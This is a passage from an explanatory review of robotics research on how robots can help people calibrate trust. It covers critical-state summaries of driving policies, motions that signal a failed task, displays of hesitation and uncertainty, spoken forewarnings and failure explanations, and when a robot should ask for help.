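Methods that teach an objective only work if its features and weights are known. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues looked for a method that would also work for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read. They start from the robot's policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a car drifts slightly to the left, but when the car in front brakes hard, nearly every action except braking ends badly. Situations like the second are critical states, and a person who has seen what the robot does in them knows the most important part of its policy.

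The researchers give two ways to find them. The first uses the network's output, which is a probability for each possible action. If nearly all the probability falls on a few actions, the state is critical. (The technical measure is entropy, which is low when the probabilities are concentrated.) The second uses action values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action:

criticality = value of the best action − average value of all actions

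If braking, coasting and accelerating are worth 10, 9.5 and 9, the difference is only 0.5. If they are worth 10, −20 and −50, the difference is 30, and the state is critical. The researchers found action values more reliable in practice.

A network trained only to maximise reward may end up always choosing the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore also rewarded their networks for acting as randomly as possible, so that the networks would act decisively only where doing so increased their reward.

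To see whether this helps people, researchers trained one driving policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, a minute of each policy's ordinary driving, or random states from each. They then looked at new situations and said how likely they would be to take over from the car.

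Only participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but most of these differences were not significant. As in the experiment on tests and feedback, people's actions or predictions showed a difference that their ratings did not.

People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take over from either policy. This could be dangerous with the worse policy, which still made mistakes that they needed to catch.

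An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 72 people and the video game Pong, shows which mistakes people notice. People trusted the policy much less when a critical state showed it making the wrong move, but their trust ratings did not fall when an important state was missing from the set. To notice the omission, they would have had to work out for themselves which states the policy should treat as critical. Similarly, a passenger who sees examples of a car stopping for red lights and at crossings may not notice that none of them shows a child running into the road.

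Researchers call a selection of this kind a policy summary. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, is another method for making one. Lee and colleagues group it with critical states because both pick situations by a rule of thumb, such as the differences between action values, rather than by modelling what the viewer would learn. A rule of thumb makes summaries easier to produce, but some of the examples may only tell people what they already know. One remedy is to let viewers request more examples. Lee and colleagues cite work by Qian and Unhelkar, who got the best results by combining examples the software chose with ones people requested.

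### Robots without a written reward

Many current robots pose a harder problem because no one wrote a reward for them. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" directly into movements. Engineers train these models largely on recordings of people doing the task, and the training score measures how closely the model reproduces the recorded movements. The score has no weight for breaking a cup or coming too close to someone's hand. The methods of Huang and Lee search for examples that reveal reward weights, so they do not apply to models trained this way.

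A robot can have a reward to teach even if nobody wrote one down. The robot that asks about dishes estimates a reward from its owner's answers, and it can teach that estimate. The driving policies in the critical-states experiment learned from a written reward for making progress and keeping clear of other cars, so the experiment doesn't show how well the critical-states method works without one.

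If a robot's model only imitates, engineers could try to infer a reward from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, then teach people the weights that fit best. This explanation is honest only if the weights also predict what the robot does in new scenes. If the robot carries a glass carefully over a white tablecloth but carelessly over a red one, no weights on speed and distance will explain the difference, and teaching people those weights would make them trust the robot too much.

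Critical states are easier to carry over, since one of the two definitions needs only the model's output. But when a model imitates people, its certainty may reflect how much the people in the recordings agreed rather than how much is at stake. If they all happened to pick up cups with their right hand, the model will choose the right hand with high certainty, although either would do. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the model will show low certainty just when it must commit to one side. To find critical states, engineers could instead make small changes to the robot's actions in a simulator and see which of them lead to an accident.

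Coverage and testing don't depend on a reward either. A manufacturer can sort a robot's recorded behaviour into strategies, such as reaching around a person or waiting for them to move, and show customers an example of each. Customers can then predict what the robot will do in a new scene and check whether they were right, although nobody can calculate their regret without a reward.

Since these models take instructions in ordinary language, people can also experiment by asking the robot to carry the plates slowly, or to keep away from the baby, and seeing whether its movements change. Some recent models write out their next steps in words before the robot moves, but a plausible sentence about safety doesn't prove that safety shaped the movement. If a robot's stated reason for a detour is the baby, it should take the direct route when the baby is gone. Engineers can check this before they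 let customers rely on its explanations.

These methods teach people what a robot tends to do, which may not tell them what it will do in a new situation. Huang and colleagues leave open how people should judge a policy that performs well in training but treats the wrong situations as critical. Their hunch is that people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

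## How can a robot show that it cannot do something, and why?

People who have learned how a robot usually behaves will still see it fail sometimes, and they often learn little from watching the failure. When the arm from the earlier example stops with its hand on a cup that is too heavy, its movement so far doesn't show that it was about to lift the cup, or why it can't.

Legible motion can't help here because the hand can't move, so it has no path to bend. Kwon and colleagues keep the hand where it is and have the rest of the robot's body make the movement that the hand can't. With the heavy cup, the robot keeps its fingers closed around the cup and raises its elbow. Kwon and colleagues call this movement an attempt, and their software computes it for each task without an animator.

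### When a failed movement is clear enough

Some failures need no such help. When an object is too far away, a robot's arm can still stretch towards it, so people can understand the failure fairly easily. In the 1930s, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky suggested that pointing begins like this, when an infant reaches for a toy that is too far away and an adult understands and brings it. The failed grasp then becomes a gesture.

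In *From Manipulation to Communicative Gesture*, Ou and Grupen had a humanoid robot learn the same gesture by trial and error. Their robot, Dexter, has two arms and a movable head with cameras, and could already reach for and grab objects on a table. The researchers moved all the objects out of reach, brought in a person, and rewarded the robot whenever its target object came close enough to grab. At first Dexter could move only its head, and it learned to look back and forth between the person and the object. Once it could also use its arms, it learned to alternate between looking at the person and reaching for the object. This took only 30 rounds with three people.

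Ou and Grupen then tested the glances on ten people and the failed reach on eight. The reach got the robot the right object more often. Glances left people unsure which of four objects the robot wanted, and 60% of them needed several tries to put the object where the robot could reach it. An outstretched hand made it clearer which object the robot wanted and where to put it. One participant had managed to help only once in response to the glances but responded to the reach almost immediately. The groups were small, and the researchers had told everyone to help when necessary, so the test is better evidence about which signal is clearer than about whether a stranger would respond to either.

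The reach also caused a misunderstanding. When someone held the object out to the robot's hand, the hand sometimes hid it from the cameras. The robot then pulled its arm back, and the person concluded that they had picked the wrong object.

The heavy cup is a harder case because the robot has already reached it, so reaching again won't show what the robot was trying to do next.

### Doing the same thing again

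Before Kwon and colleagues, robots that used motion to signal a failure mostly repeated a movement. Kwon and colleagues trace one version of this to *Learning and interacting in human-robot domains* (Nicolescu and Mataric, 2001), where a mobile robot repeatedly carries out the failing action. An arm that did this with the heavy cup would reach for it, grip it, back away and start again.

A robot can also try to show that it needs help by rolling back and forth in front of an obstacle. *Making a Mobile Robot to Express its Mind by Motion Overlap* (Kobayashi and Yamada, 2009) bases this motion on human behavior. Someone who hovers in front of a closed door with their arms full obviously needs help, so a cleaning robot that rolls back and forth in front of a chair might look as if it needs help too.

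They tested this with 17 people and a small wheeled robot on a desktop, with two paper cups as obstacles. Participants were asked to imagine that the robot was sweeping, and could help if they thought it needed help. Each person did three trials in random order, one for each signal: moving 10 millimetres back and forth, sounding a buzzer, and blinking a red light. Nine people moved a cup after the movement, five after the buzzer and four after the light. The overall difference was significant, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the movement was not significantly better than either of the other signals at the 5% level.

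The order of the trials complicates the result further:

| Signal | Helped when it was the first signal they met | Helped when they had already met another |
|---|---|---|
| Back and forth | 0 of 5 | 9 of 12 |
| Buzzer | 2 of 6 | 3 of 11 |
| Light | 2 of 6 | 2 of 11 |

Five people saw the movement in their first trial, and none of them helped in that trial or in the two later ones. The groups were small, so this may be chance, but it gives no sign that people understand the movement straight away. The movement may have worked well when it came later because people had already had time to wonder what the robot was trying to do.

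The set-up could explain some of the confusion. The robot gave the same signal at walls as at cups, and it always met a wall first, so the first time participants saw the signal, it apparently meant that they should move something nobody could move. Rolling back and forth shows that the robot can't go on, but people have to work out the rest from what is in front of it. That may be enough for a vacuum cleaner facing a chair, since there is little else it could be trying to do but get past, but it would not be enough for an arm touching a shelf, because the arm might be trying to push, pull, lift or slide it.

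Repeating the action has a related weakness because the robot never shows the part of the task it can't do.

### Imitating the missing movement

Kwon and colleagues describe a failed task using two positions of the robot's hand. The failure point, x_f, is where the hand can make no more progress, and the desired pose, x_d, is where it would have ended up had it succeeded. For the heavy cup, x_f is where the hand grips the cup and x_d is directly above it.

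The robot first moves to the failure point as it normally would. It then follows the attempt trajectory ξ, which the software finds by minimising

c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖²

under two conditions: the hand stays at x_f the whole time, and the robot doesn't collide with anything. Here ξ(t) is the robot's configuration at step t. The cost c measures how little the attempt resembles the missing movement. The sum grows when the configuration changes a lot from one step to the next, so it keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness matters compared with resemblance.

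The arm needs a spare joint to do this. It takes six numbers to specify a hand's position and angle, so an arm with seven joints has one left over. That is why a person can grip the edge of a table and still swing their elbow up and down. An arm with six joints generally can't make this kind of attempt if it is bolted to the floor. Kwon and colleagues used a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot whose base could also move.

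The formula does not define "resemble", and the obvious definitions are poor. Kwon and colleagues tried three cost functions. In each, d measures the difference between two movements. The robot's configuration is ξ(0) at the start of the attempt and ξ(T) at the end, and q_d is the configuration it would have had at the end of a successful task.

The configuration cost compares joint angles:

d(ξ(T) − ξ(0), q_d − ξ(0))

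The body-point cost compares positions in space. For points such as the elbow and the shoulder, it asks whether each one moves the way it would have moved if the task had succeeded:

Σ d(movement of the point, its movement in a successful task)

The hand-emulation cost compares the same kind of points with the hand instead. It asks whether the elbow, the shoulder and the base move the way the *hand* would have moved:

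Σ d(movement of the point, x_d − x_f)

The researchers compared the costs on two tasks, lifting the heavy cup and pushing a shelf that won't budge:

| What the attempt imitates | Lifting the cup | Pushing the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The joint angles of a successful task | The elbow moves down | The robot backs away from the shelf |
| Each body point's own path | The movement looks like lifting | The robot swings to the left |
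| The hand's missing path | The elbow rises | The robot moves towards the shelf |

The swing to the left is odd, given how closely the cost function copies a successful push. During a real push, the arm straightens and the elbow, which had been sticking out to the robot's right, moves in to the left. Nobody watching would notice this, because the hand and the shelf are moving forwards together. But when the hand can't move, the software can only imitate the sideways shift of the elbow and shoulder, which it exaggerates.

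The robot backs away for a similar reason. A successful push ends with the arm stretched out. If the hand has to stay on the shelf, the robot can stretch its arm only by moving its body backwards, which people could easily mistake for pulling.

People need to see which way the robot was trying to move the object, and only the hand's path shows this. The hand-emulation cost makes the robot use whichever parts can still move to show that direction, even if the motion looks less realistic.

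### Direction and size

The measure d also matters. An attempt should go in the right direction, but it should be big enough to notice as well, and the two can pull against each other. Write v₁ for the movement a body point makes, v₂ for the movement it should imitate and θ for the angle between them. Kwon and colleagues considered these measures:

- **Squared distance:** ‖v₁ − v₂‖²
- **Dot product:** −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ cos θ
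- **Projection:** −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

Squared distance is lowest when the two movements match exactly, so an elbow that moves farther than the hand would have moved counts as an error. With this measure, the robot barely moved when it tried to push the shelf. The dot product increases with the size of the movement, but a large movement in a poor direction can score higher than a small one in the right direction. With this measure, the elbow twisted in towards the middle of the robot's body during the lift.

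The projection measure adds a setting, k, for how much direction counts. Suppose the missing movement is straight up, which we can write as (0, 0, 1), and that the software is choosing between two movements of the elbow. One goes straight up by 0.10 metres. The other goes 0.20 metres sideways and 0.15 metres up, so it covers 0.25 metres in all, and the cosine of its angle to the vertical is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. With the minus sign left off, so that higher is better, the scores are:

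| Elbow movement | k = 1 (dot product) | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up, (0, 0, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Oblique, (0.20, 0, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.003 |

The dot product gives the oblique movement a higher score than the straight one, even though the oblique movement goes farther sideways than up. When k is 3, the oblique movement's length of 0.25 is multiplied by 0.6 three times, so it scores clearly lower than the straight movement. The straight movement's score is the same for any k because its cosine is 1.

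(The setting has to be an odd number. With k = 2, an elbow that moved straight *down* by 0.10 metres would have a cosine of −1, which squares to 1, and would score as well as one that moved straight up. Kwon and colleagues used 9 when they compared the costs and 3 for the attempts in their studies.)

A larger movement in the right direction always scores better under this measure, but the smoothness term prevents the runaway exaggeration that occurs in legible motion. If an attempt has a fixed number of steps and covers twice the distance, the smoothness penalty is about four times as large, so at some point a bigger movement adds more to the penalty than it gains on the measure. That point depends on λ, which the researchers chose themselves, much as someone has to choose the limit on a legible path.

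They also chose the winning combination, hand emulation with the projection measure, by looking at the movements it produced. No outside viewers compared it with the other cost functions. This probably doesn't matter much for obvious mistakes, such as an elbow that sinks during a lift, but finer choices, such as the value of k, rest on little more than the researchers' own visual judgment.

### Fast attempts, three times

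An attempt ends with the robot in a strained position, so the robot reverses the movement to return to where it started. Kwon and colleagues call this the rewind. They ran two online studies to find out how fast the attempt should be and whether the robot should repeat it. Both studies used videos of five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, pulling open a locked cabinet, pressing down a locked door handle, pushing a shelf forwards and pushing a shelf sideways.

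In the timing study, 60 people each watched one of the tasks with the attempt shown at fast, moderate and slow speeds. The rewind was always moderate. The fast attempt made the goal easiest to identify and the cause clearest, and 58% of participants ranked it first. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the speed shows that the attempt is the purposeful part, which the robot puts its energy into, while the rewind looks like ordinary repositioning.

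In the repetition study, another 60 people compared a single attempt with three in a row. Three attempts made the goal and the cause significantly clearer. So repetition, the basis of the older methods, is still useful when the robot has something informative to repeat.

In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't, then asked which version expressed this best. The answers are therefore design advice from people who already knew what the robot was meant to convey. The main study tested whether people could work this out for themselves.

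### What viewers worked out

For the main study, Kwon and colleagues recruited 120 people online and showed each of them one task, without an explanation. Half saw three fast attempts with moderate rewinds. The other half saw repeated failure, in which the arm went to the failure point, backed off and returned, also three times and at the same speeds. Twelve people saw each version of each task.

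Participants first wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, then rated and ranked four possible goals, one of which was correct. For the cup, the wrong goals were pushing it, pulling it and knocking it over. Participants did the same for the cause of the failure. The wrong answers there were that the robot had broken down or crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission.

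| | Repeated failure | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the correct goal first | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct goal | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Average rank of the correct cause | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The answers that people wrote in their own words showed the same pattern. Those who had seen the attempt were significantly more likely to name the correct goal (p = 0.0003) and the correct cause (p = 0.0002). These answers are a useful check on the multiple-choice results, because a person who would never have thought of "the shelf is stuck" can still pick it from a list.

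Repeated failure showed people the goal better than the cause. Ranking the four goals at random would give the correct one an average rank of 2.5, so an average of 1.65 means that people understood a good deal about the goal. Random ranking would put the correct cause at 3 if there were five options, or at 2.5 if there were four. (People rated five causes, but it's unclear from the paper whether they also ranked all five.) Either way, people who watched the arm fail three times did no better than guessing at identifying why it was failing.

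Seeing the robot attempt the task clarified its goal most in the two pushing tasks. A hand resting against a shelf could be there for many reasons, while a hand closing around a cup is probably about to pick it up. Kwon and colleagues note that the goal of lifting was already fairly clear without an attempt, so the cup, their opening example, is one of the cases that needed it less. There, an attempt mostly helps explain why the robot has not lifted the cup, since a robot that had crashed or was waiting for permission would not be straining to lift it.

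At the end, everyone also saw the other version of the robot and compared the two. The version that made attempts seemed more trustworthy to them and a better teammate. They were also more willing to help it and to work with it in future, and it reminded them more of an animated character. All these differences were significant.

These ratings need more caution than the results on understanding. People rated the two versions side by side after several minutes of questions about what the robot was trying to do, so they had good reason to prefer the version that made this easier to work out. They also did not have to get up and help the robot. In Kobayashi and Yamada's experiment, where people could move the cup, eight of the 17 never did, whichever signal the robot gave.

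The higher trust is also a little strange, since both robots failed at the same task. When a robot fails clearly, people have good reason to rely more on its signals, but no reason to think it will lift the next cup. People's answers to a single question about trust don't show whether they trust the robot's signals or its ability.

### Too heavy or too weak?

One answer about the cause was that the robot was not strong enough. Kwon and colleagues counted this as plausible rather than wrong, and the attempt did not significantly change how people rated it. Their method isn't meant to distinguish a cup that is too heavy from a robot that is too weak, and an elbow movement couldn't easily do so because the two would look the same. If people also ranked this answer, some who put the correct cause second may have put "not strong enough" first, which would make the correct cause's average rank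 of 1.98 better than it looks.

The reason for the failure hardly matters to someone who steps in to lift a cup, because they will lift it either way. It matters more for the locked cabinet, where someone who thinks the robot is weak will pull harder on the door instead of looking for the key. The reason also affects which tasks people give the robot next. They will stop giving it heavy things if they blame its strength, but may hand it a full jug if they blame an unusual cup.

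The formula takes into account only that the hand can't move and where it should have gone, so it produces the same attempt whatever is holding the hand back. People see the rest of the robot straining and infer an outside obstacle, which is correct for a heavy cup or a locked door. But if a faulty force sensor stopped the arm from lifting a light cup, the software would produce the same struggle, and people would draw the wrong conclusion with more confidence than if the arm had simply stopped. The attempt therefore informs people correctly only if the cause has been diagnosed correctly.

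The method assumes that a movement resembling the one the robot cannot make will remind people of it, whereas the legibility formula calculates what an observer would conclude. This assumption could fail when two tasks call for similar attempts. A natural extension would be to list the tasks that people might confuse, such as pushing and pulling, and choose the attempt that best distinguishes them.

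All three studies used videos of a simulated robot. A real arm that raises its elbow while gripping a full cup has to keep the cup from tipping, and an elbow that swings out three times takes up room that a person coming to help may need. Computation time should be less of a problem. It is about half a second when the base stays still and a few seconds when the base can move, so a robot that discovers its failure in the middle of a task could respond after a pause that people would tolerate. Those times apply when the arm's posture at the failure point is already set, as it is for a robot that has just found that the cup won't move. When Kwon and colleagues compared cost functions, the software could also choose that posture to suit the attempt, so attempts made on the spot may be less clear than the ones they examined.

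The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. Repeated failure was the best automatic method available at the time, but a designer could also animate a reaction by hand or have the robot speak a sentence. Kwon and colleagues leave open when a robot should combine an attempt with speech.

### Failures that the elbow can't act out

The method covers tasks in which the hand gets stuck when it should have moved an object or moved with it. Kwon and colleagues name two kinds of failure that it doesn't cover. In a grasping failure, the fingers can't get hold of the object, so the hand may be exactly where it should be. In a perception failure, the robot can't see or recognise what it is looking for, and its arm isn't the cause. In both cases, the hand has no unfinished path from x_f to x_d for the elbow to imitate.

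Ngo (2024) included both in an in-person experiment. The robot moved blocks and failed because a block was out of reach or the wrong size, or because it could not grasp or perceive the block. It explained the failure with its head alone, or with its head and one of arm movements, a projected image or speech. People preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations. This suggests that movement is a poor way to explain some kinds of failure. For example, it is hard to think of a gesture for "I can see two blocks and can't tell which one you mean". The result doesn't show that people would have preferred speech to an optimised attempt when a block was stuck.

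Expressive movement may add little when a plain movement already explains the failure. *ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built at Apple that looks like a desk lamp and has a six-jointed arm. In one video, a person asks it to move to a spot it can't reach. The functional version moves towards the spot until it hits its limit, then states the error aloud. The expressive version hesitates first, stretches at the limit, looks back at the person and shakes its head before it speaks.

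Twenty-one people, recruited within the company, rated the two versions in this scene and five others. Across all six, expressive movement raised the average rating from 29 to 56 out of 100. But in the failure scene, as in two others where the lamp served mainly as a tool, expressive movement made no significant difference to how intelligent or engaging the robot seemed, or to how willing people were to interact with it. One participant remarked that the functional lamp "seemed to struggle" too. That lamp had reached as far as it could in the right direction and then said what was wrong, so it had already shown both its goal and the cause of the failure. With only 21 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not measure whether expressive movement helped anyone understand the failure.

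This fits Ou and Grupen's result with the outstretched arm. A designer can therefore first check where the robot gets stuck. If it can still move some way towards its goal, its ordinary movement may be enough to show the problem. If it gets stuck on contact, as with a cup, a door or a shelf, it needs to attempt the task or explain the problem in some other way.

A robot may also be physically able to do a task but unsure what it is looking at. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, point out that this is different from being incapable. If the robot showed its uncertainty by straining its arm at a cup, the movement would wrongly suggest that it was physically unable to do the task.

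## How can a machine admit doubt or limits before it fails?

A robot arm that can lift either of two cups may still need more information, such as a pointing gesture or a few more words, to determine which one its owner wants. A robot that cannot do a task instead needs a person to do it or remove the obstacle.

A robot can also admit doubt before it acts. A robot arm can detect that a cup is too heavy only when it tries to lift it, but its software can calculate before the arm moves that two cups are about equally likely to be the right one. Manufacturers also know some limits in advance, such as that their robot often mishears people.

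### What a pause tells people

People read doubt into the timing of a movement, even when its path stays the same. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed 61 people videos of an arm carrying a cup to a handover point and asked them to describe the robot in their own words. Many used terms like "careful" or "hesitant". Another 40 people then rated four versions of the movement, slow and fast, each with and without a pause.

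Pausing made the robot seem less confident, but also less competent and less natural. Moving slowly made it seem only somewhat less confident, a smaller drop than pausing caused, and had almost no effect on how competent it seemed. A designer who wants a robot to look unsure but still competent should therefore probably slow the whole movement down, although people also thought a slower arm was carrying something heavier.

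Where the arm slows down also matters. In another test with 40 people, the arm got the highest confidence ratings when it started fast and then slowed down, apparently because it seemed to be taking care over the handover. Slowing down just before the cup would therefore be a poor way to express doubt.

Zhou and colleagues explain these impressions with an observer model like the one for legible motion. The observer assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves, and that it sees better when it moves slowly or stands still. It wants to finish quickly but also to be certain by the end, so it minimises

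cost = k × duration + 1/(final certainty)

Here k is how much time matters. Certainty is the inverse of the variance in the robot's estimate, and each stretch of the movement adds to it:

added certainty = time × τ/(1 + r × speed)

τ is how much the robot learns per second when it stands still, and r is how quickly movement spoils its view.

Suppose a confident robot starts with a certainty of 1 and an unsure one with 0.5, and that k is 0.6. Moving to the handover point takes one second and adds 0.2 to the certainty. Pausing on the way takes another second and adds 0.8. (The last two numbers are invented.) The costs are then:

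| | Keeps moving | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Confident robot | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| Unsure robot | 2.03 | 1.87 |

Pausing is worth the delay only for an unsure robot. If the observer starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be sure or unsure, and costs have a weight of 5, Bayes' rule gives a 77% probability that a robot is unsure if it pauses and 28% if it keeps moving.

The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's average ratings of confidence (0.86, compared with about 0.3 for the same model fitted to random data). However, the researchers fitted the model to the same eight timings they tested it on, and they didn't use it to generate new timings and test whether people understood them.

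### Hesitating like a person

People also hesitate when two of them reach for the same thing, and the way they stop or draw back helps settle who goes first. Researchers have recorded these movements and programmed robot arms to reproduce their typical pattern of acceleration, which people in online surveys recognised as hesitation. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon and colleagues present software that generates these movements for a robot negotiating with a person over a shared object. But the robot's doubt here is about whose turn it is, and it may be completely sure what the object is.

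Bector and colleagues deal with doubt about what the robot sees. They describe the robot's behaviour with two numbers from −1 to 1. Commitment is how strongly it moves towards its goal or away from it, and vigilance is how much of its movement goes into looking around. A confident robot has high commitment and low vigilance. A curious one is high on both, a fearful one backs away while staying vigilant, and a hesitant one is near zero on both. (The researchers base the two numbers on Laban Movement Analysis, a vocabulary for describing the quality of human movement.)

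To turn this into robot motion, they split the velocity of the hand, v, into a part along the line to the goal and a part across it:

progress = v · ĝ

change of bearing = ‖v⊥‖/‖g‖

The vector g runs from the hand to the goal, ĝ is its direction, and v⊥ is the part of the velocity perpendicular to g. Suppose the hand is 0.5 metres from a cup and moves towards it at 0.06 metres per second and sideways at 0.08. Its progress, which expresses commitment, is 0.06 metres per second. Its bearing changes by 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 radians, or about 9 degrees, per second, and this change expresses vigilance.

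This gives the hand four basic movements. It can approach, retreat, pause, or "probe" by circling the target at a constant distance. Bector and colleagues add a twitch, in which the arm uses a spare joint to move while the hand stays in place. A slow, large twitch can look like a tilt of the head, and a fast, small one like a shiver.

Eleven measurements, which they call descriptors, specify how the arm performs these movements:

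- the acceleration of the approach
- the number and length of pauses
- the number, distance and acceleration of retreats
- the horizontal and vertical angles of the probes
- the angle and speed of the tilts
- the size of the shivers

A designer can learn from the mathematics what can be varied, but not which values look hesitant. The researchers therefore programmed a real arm, asked three professional movement experts to comment on its movements, and adjusted the values. For example, they added the shiver in the fearful movement because of the experts' comments.

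They then showed animations of four movements to 55 people, who chose from confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, none and other:

| Intended state | Movement | Chose the intended state |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | Approach with sideways looks and two pauses | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three retreats | 34 of 55 |
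| Fearful | Four pauses, an abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 of 55 |

The intended state was the most common answer each time, but 13 people thought the curious robot was hesitant, and 14 thought the hesitant robot was fearful. Participants also saw all four movements together, so they could match some of them by elimination. Before they saw the options, they most often called the hesitant robot "confused", which suggests that they understood the general idea without the label.

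The same people also compared pairs of movements that differed in one descriptor. In 13 of 20 comparisons, they chose one version significantly more often as the stronger expression. The number of retreats had the clearest effect, with 54 people finding the movement with more retreats more hesitant and one person finding it less so. Longer pauses made the robot seem more hesitant or fearful, but not more curious. Larger shivers and faster retreats made no reliable difference, perhaps because they were too brief or too small to notice on a screen.

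Designers still have to choose these movements by hand. The software doesn't use the robot's actual uncertainty to calculate how often it should pause or retreat, so a robot could look hesitant when it is sure of what it sees. Participants in the study also weren't asked what the robot was unsure about. An owner can probably guess why the arm hesitates between two cups, but may not know whether hesitation in front of a single cup is about the cup, the handle or the instruction.

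### Saying what the robot can do

A robot can name the problem in words. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, had 120 people order food from a humanoid robot waiter in a laboratory kitchen and analysed the data from 113 of them. Each person ordered three times from a robot using one of three strategies. When it noticed a misunderstanding, the baseline robot only apologised, while the reactive robot also explained what it had heard and what it had expected to hear. The proactive robot said at the start that it would seat guests and take orders, and that it might mishear them, in which case they should repeat themselves.

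| | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Would use it again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance, first order | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
| Words per utterance, third order | 6.92 | 7.51 | 8.15 |

People gave these ratings after the first order. They enjoyed the proactive robot significantly more than the baseline one and were significantly more willing to use it again, but their ratings of ease of use and trust did not differ significantly between the two. (The paper reports F = 1.48 for willingness to use the robot again, which would not be significant, but its means and standard deviations imply a larger value.) The reactive robot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other robot.

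People also spoke to the proactive robot in longer sentences. Reimann and colleagues take this as a sign that people expected it to understand ordinary conversation, which it could. Longer sentences do not show that more orders were correct, though. Recordings of the lowest-rated conversations are better evidence that the announcement informed people. When the robot failed to hear them, people who had heard the announcement repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while those with the baseline robot looked confused and waited.

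The reactive robot may have done worse partly because it misheard more. In a random sample of 30 conversations, ten for each strategy, it had seven serious misunderstandings, compared with three for the baseline robot and five for the proactive one. It also gave no explanation when it didn't notice a problem, for instance because it had heard nothing.

Robots are bad at noticing their own mistakes from people's faces. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 40 people talking to a robot that made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting them. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers' best computer model couldn't predict these answers from the videos. It scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although a model of the same design scored 0.78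 on clips of obvious confusion. Seventeen people who watched a sample of the clips without sound did little better, classifying 56% correctly.

Perhaps having a button to complain with made people less likely to frown. Still, a robot that waits for a puzzled look before admitting a mistake will often fail to admit it. It could ask "Did I get that right?" when a mistake would matter.

### Forewarning and apology

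A robot can also warn people about a particular task. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010), 317 people read about Chris, who asks a robot for a Coke and gets a Sprite. In some versions, the robot warned Chris beforehand that it "might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas". After the mistake, the robot apologised, offered the drink for free, offered to try again or look at a picture of a Coke, or just said "OK", depending on the version.

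When the robot gave no warning before the mistake and did nothing to make up for it, ratings of how satisfied Chris would be fell from 4.64 to 2.16 out of 5, and ratings of how willing Chris would be to use the service again fell from 4.61 to 2.58. Warning people beforehand and trying to make amends both reduced the damage. The apology worked best for people who value a good relationship with whoever serves them, and the free drink worked best for those who care more about efficient service.

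These were judgments about a character in a story, so they may not predict how a real customer would react. In the versions with a forewarning, readers also learned that the cans confused the robot, which may have made them more forgiving. More importantly, Chris gets the wrong drink whether or not the robot warns him. If the robot knows beforehand that it may confuse the cans, it would do better to ask for the picture then.

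### Explanations that help people fix the problem

To help a robot, people need to know more than that it has failed. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) simulated a robot that had to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and tested which information helped people without technical training. For example, when the robot couldn't find a milk carton, one group got no explanation. The other groups were told that it couldn't find the carton. Depending on the group, they were also told why (the carton was hidden behind something), what the robot had last done successfully (scanned the table), or both.

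People were best at identifying the problem and its solution when the explanation included both the cause of the failure and the last successful step. Knowing the cause lets them see what to change, and knowing the last successful step probably saves them from looking for faults in the earlier ones. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) had already found that people chose better remedies when an explanation included the cause than when it only named the failed action.

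Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to translate the robot's internal state into such explanations. In a second study, its explanations worked as well as handwritten ones, even in an office that was not part of its training. The approach still depends on the robot identifying what went wrong and on an ordinary person being able to fix it. Most people can move an object that hides the milk, but they couldn't repair a motor even if told that it had failed.

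It may be best for a robot to explain a failure before anyone asks. Reimann and colleagues cite work by LeMasurier and colleagues, who found that people considered a robot more trustworthy and intelligent when it explained failures proactively rather than reactively.

### When to ask for help

If the robot asks about everything, people might as well do the job themselves, but if it never asks, it will sometimes put a metal bowl in the microwave. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Their robot gets its instructions in ordinary language, and a large language model plans what it should do:

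1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model is then set the multiple-choice question of which step is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The software discards every option whose score is below a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

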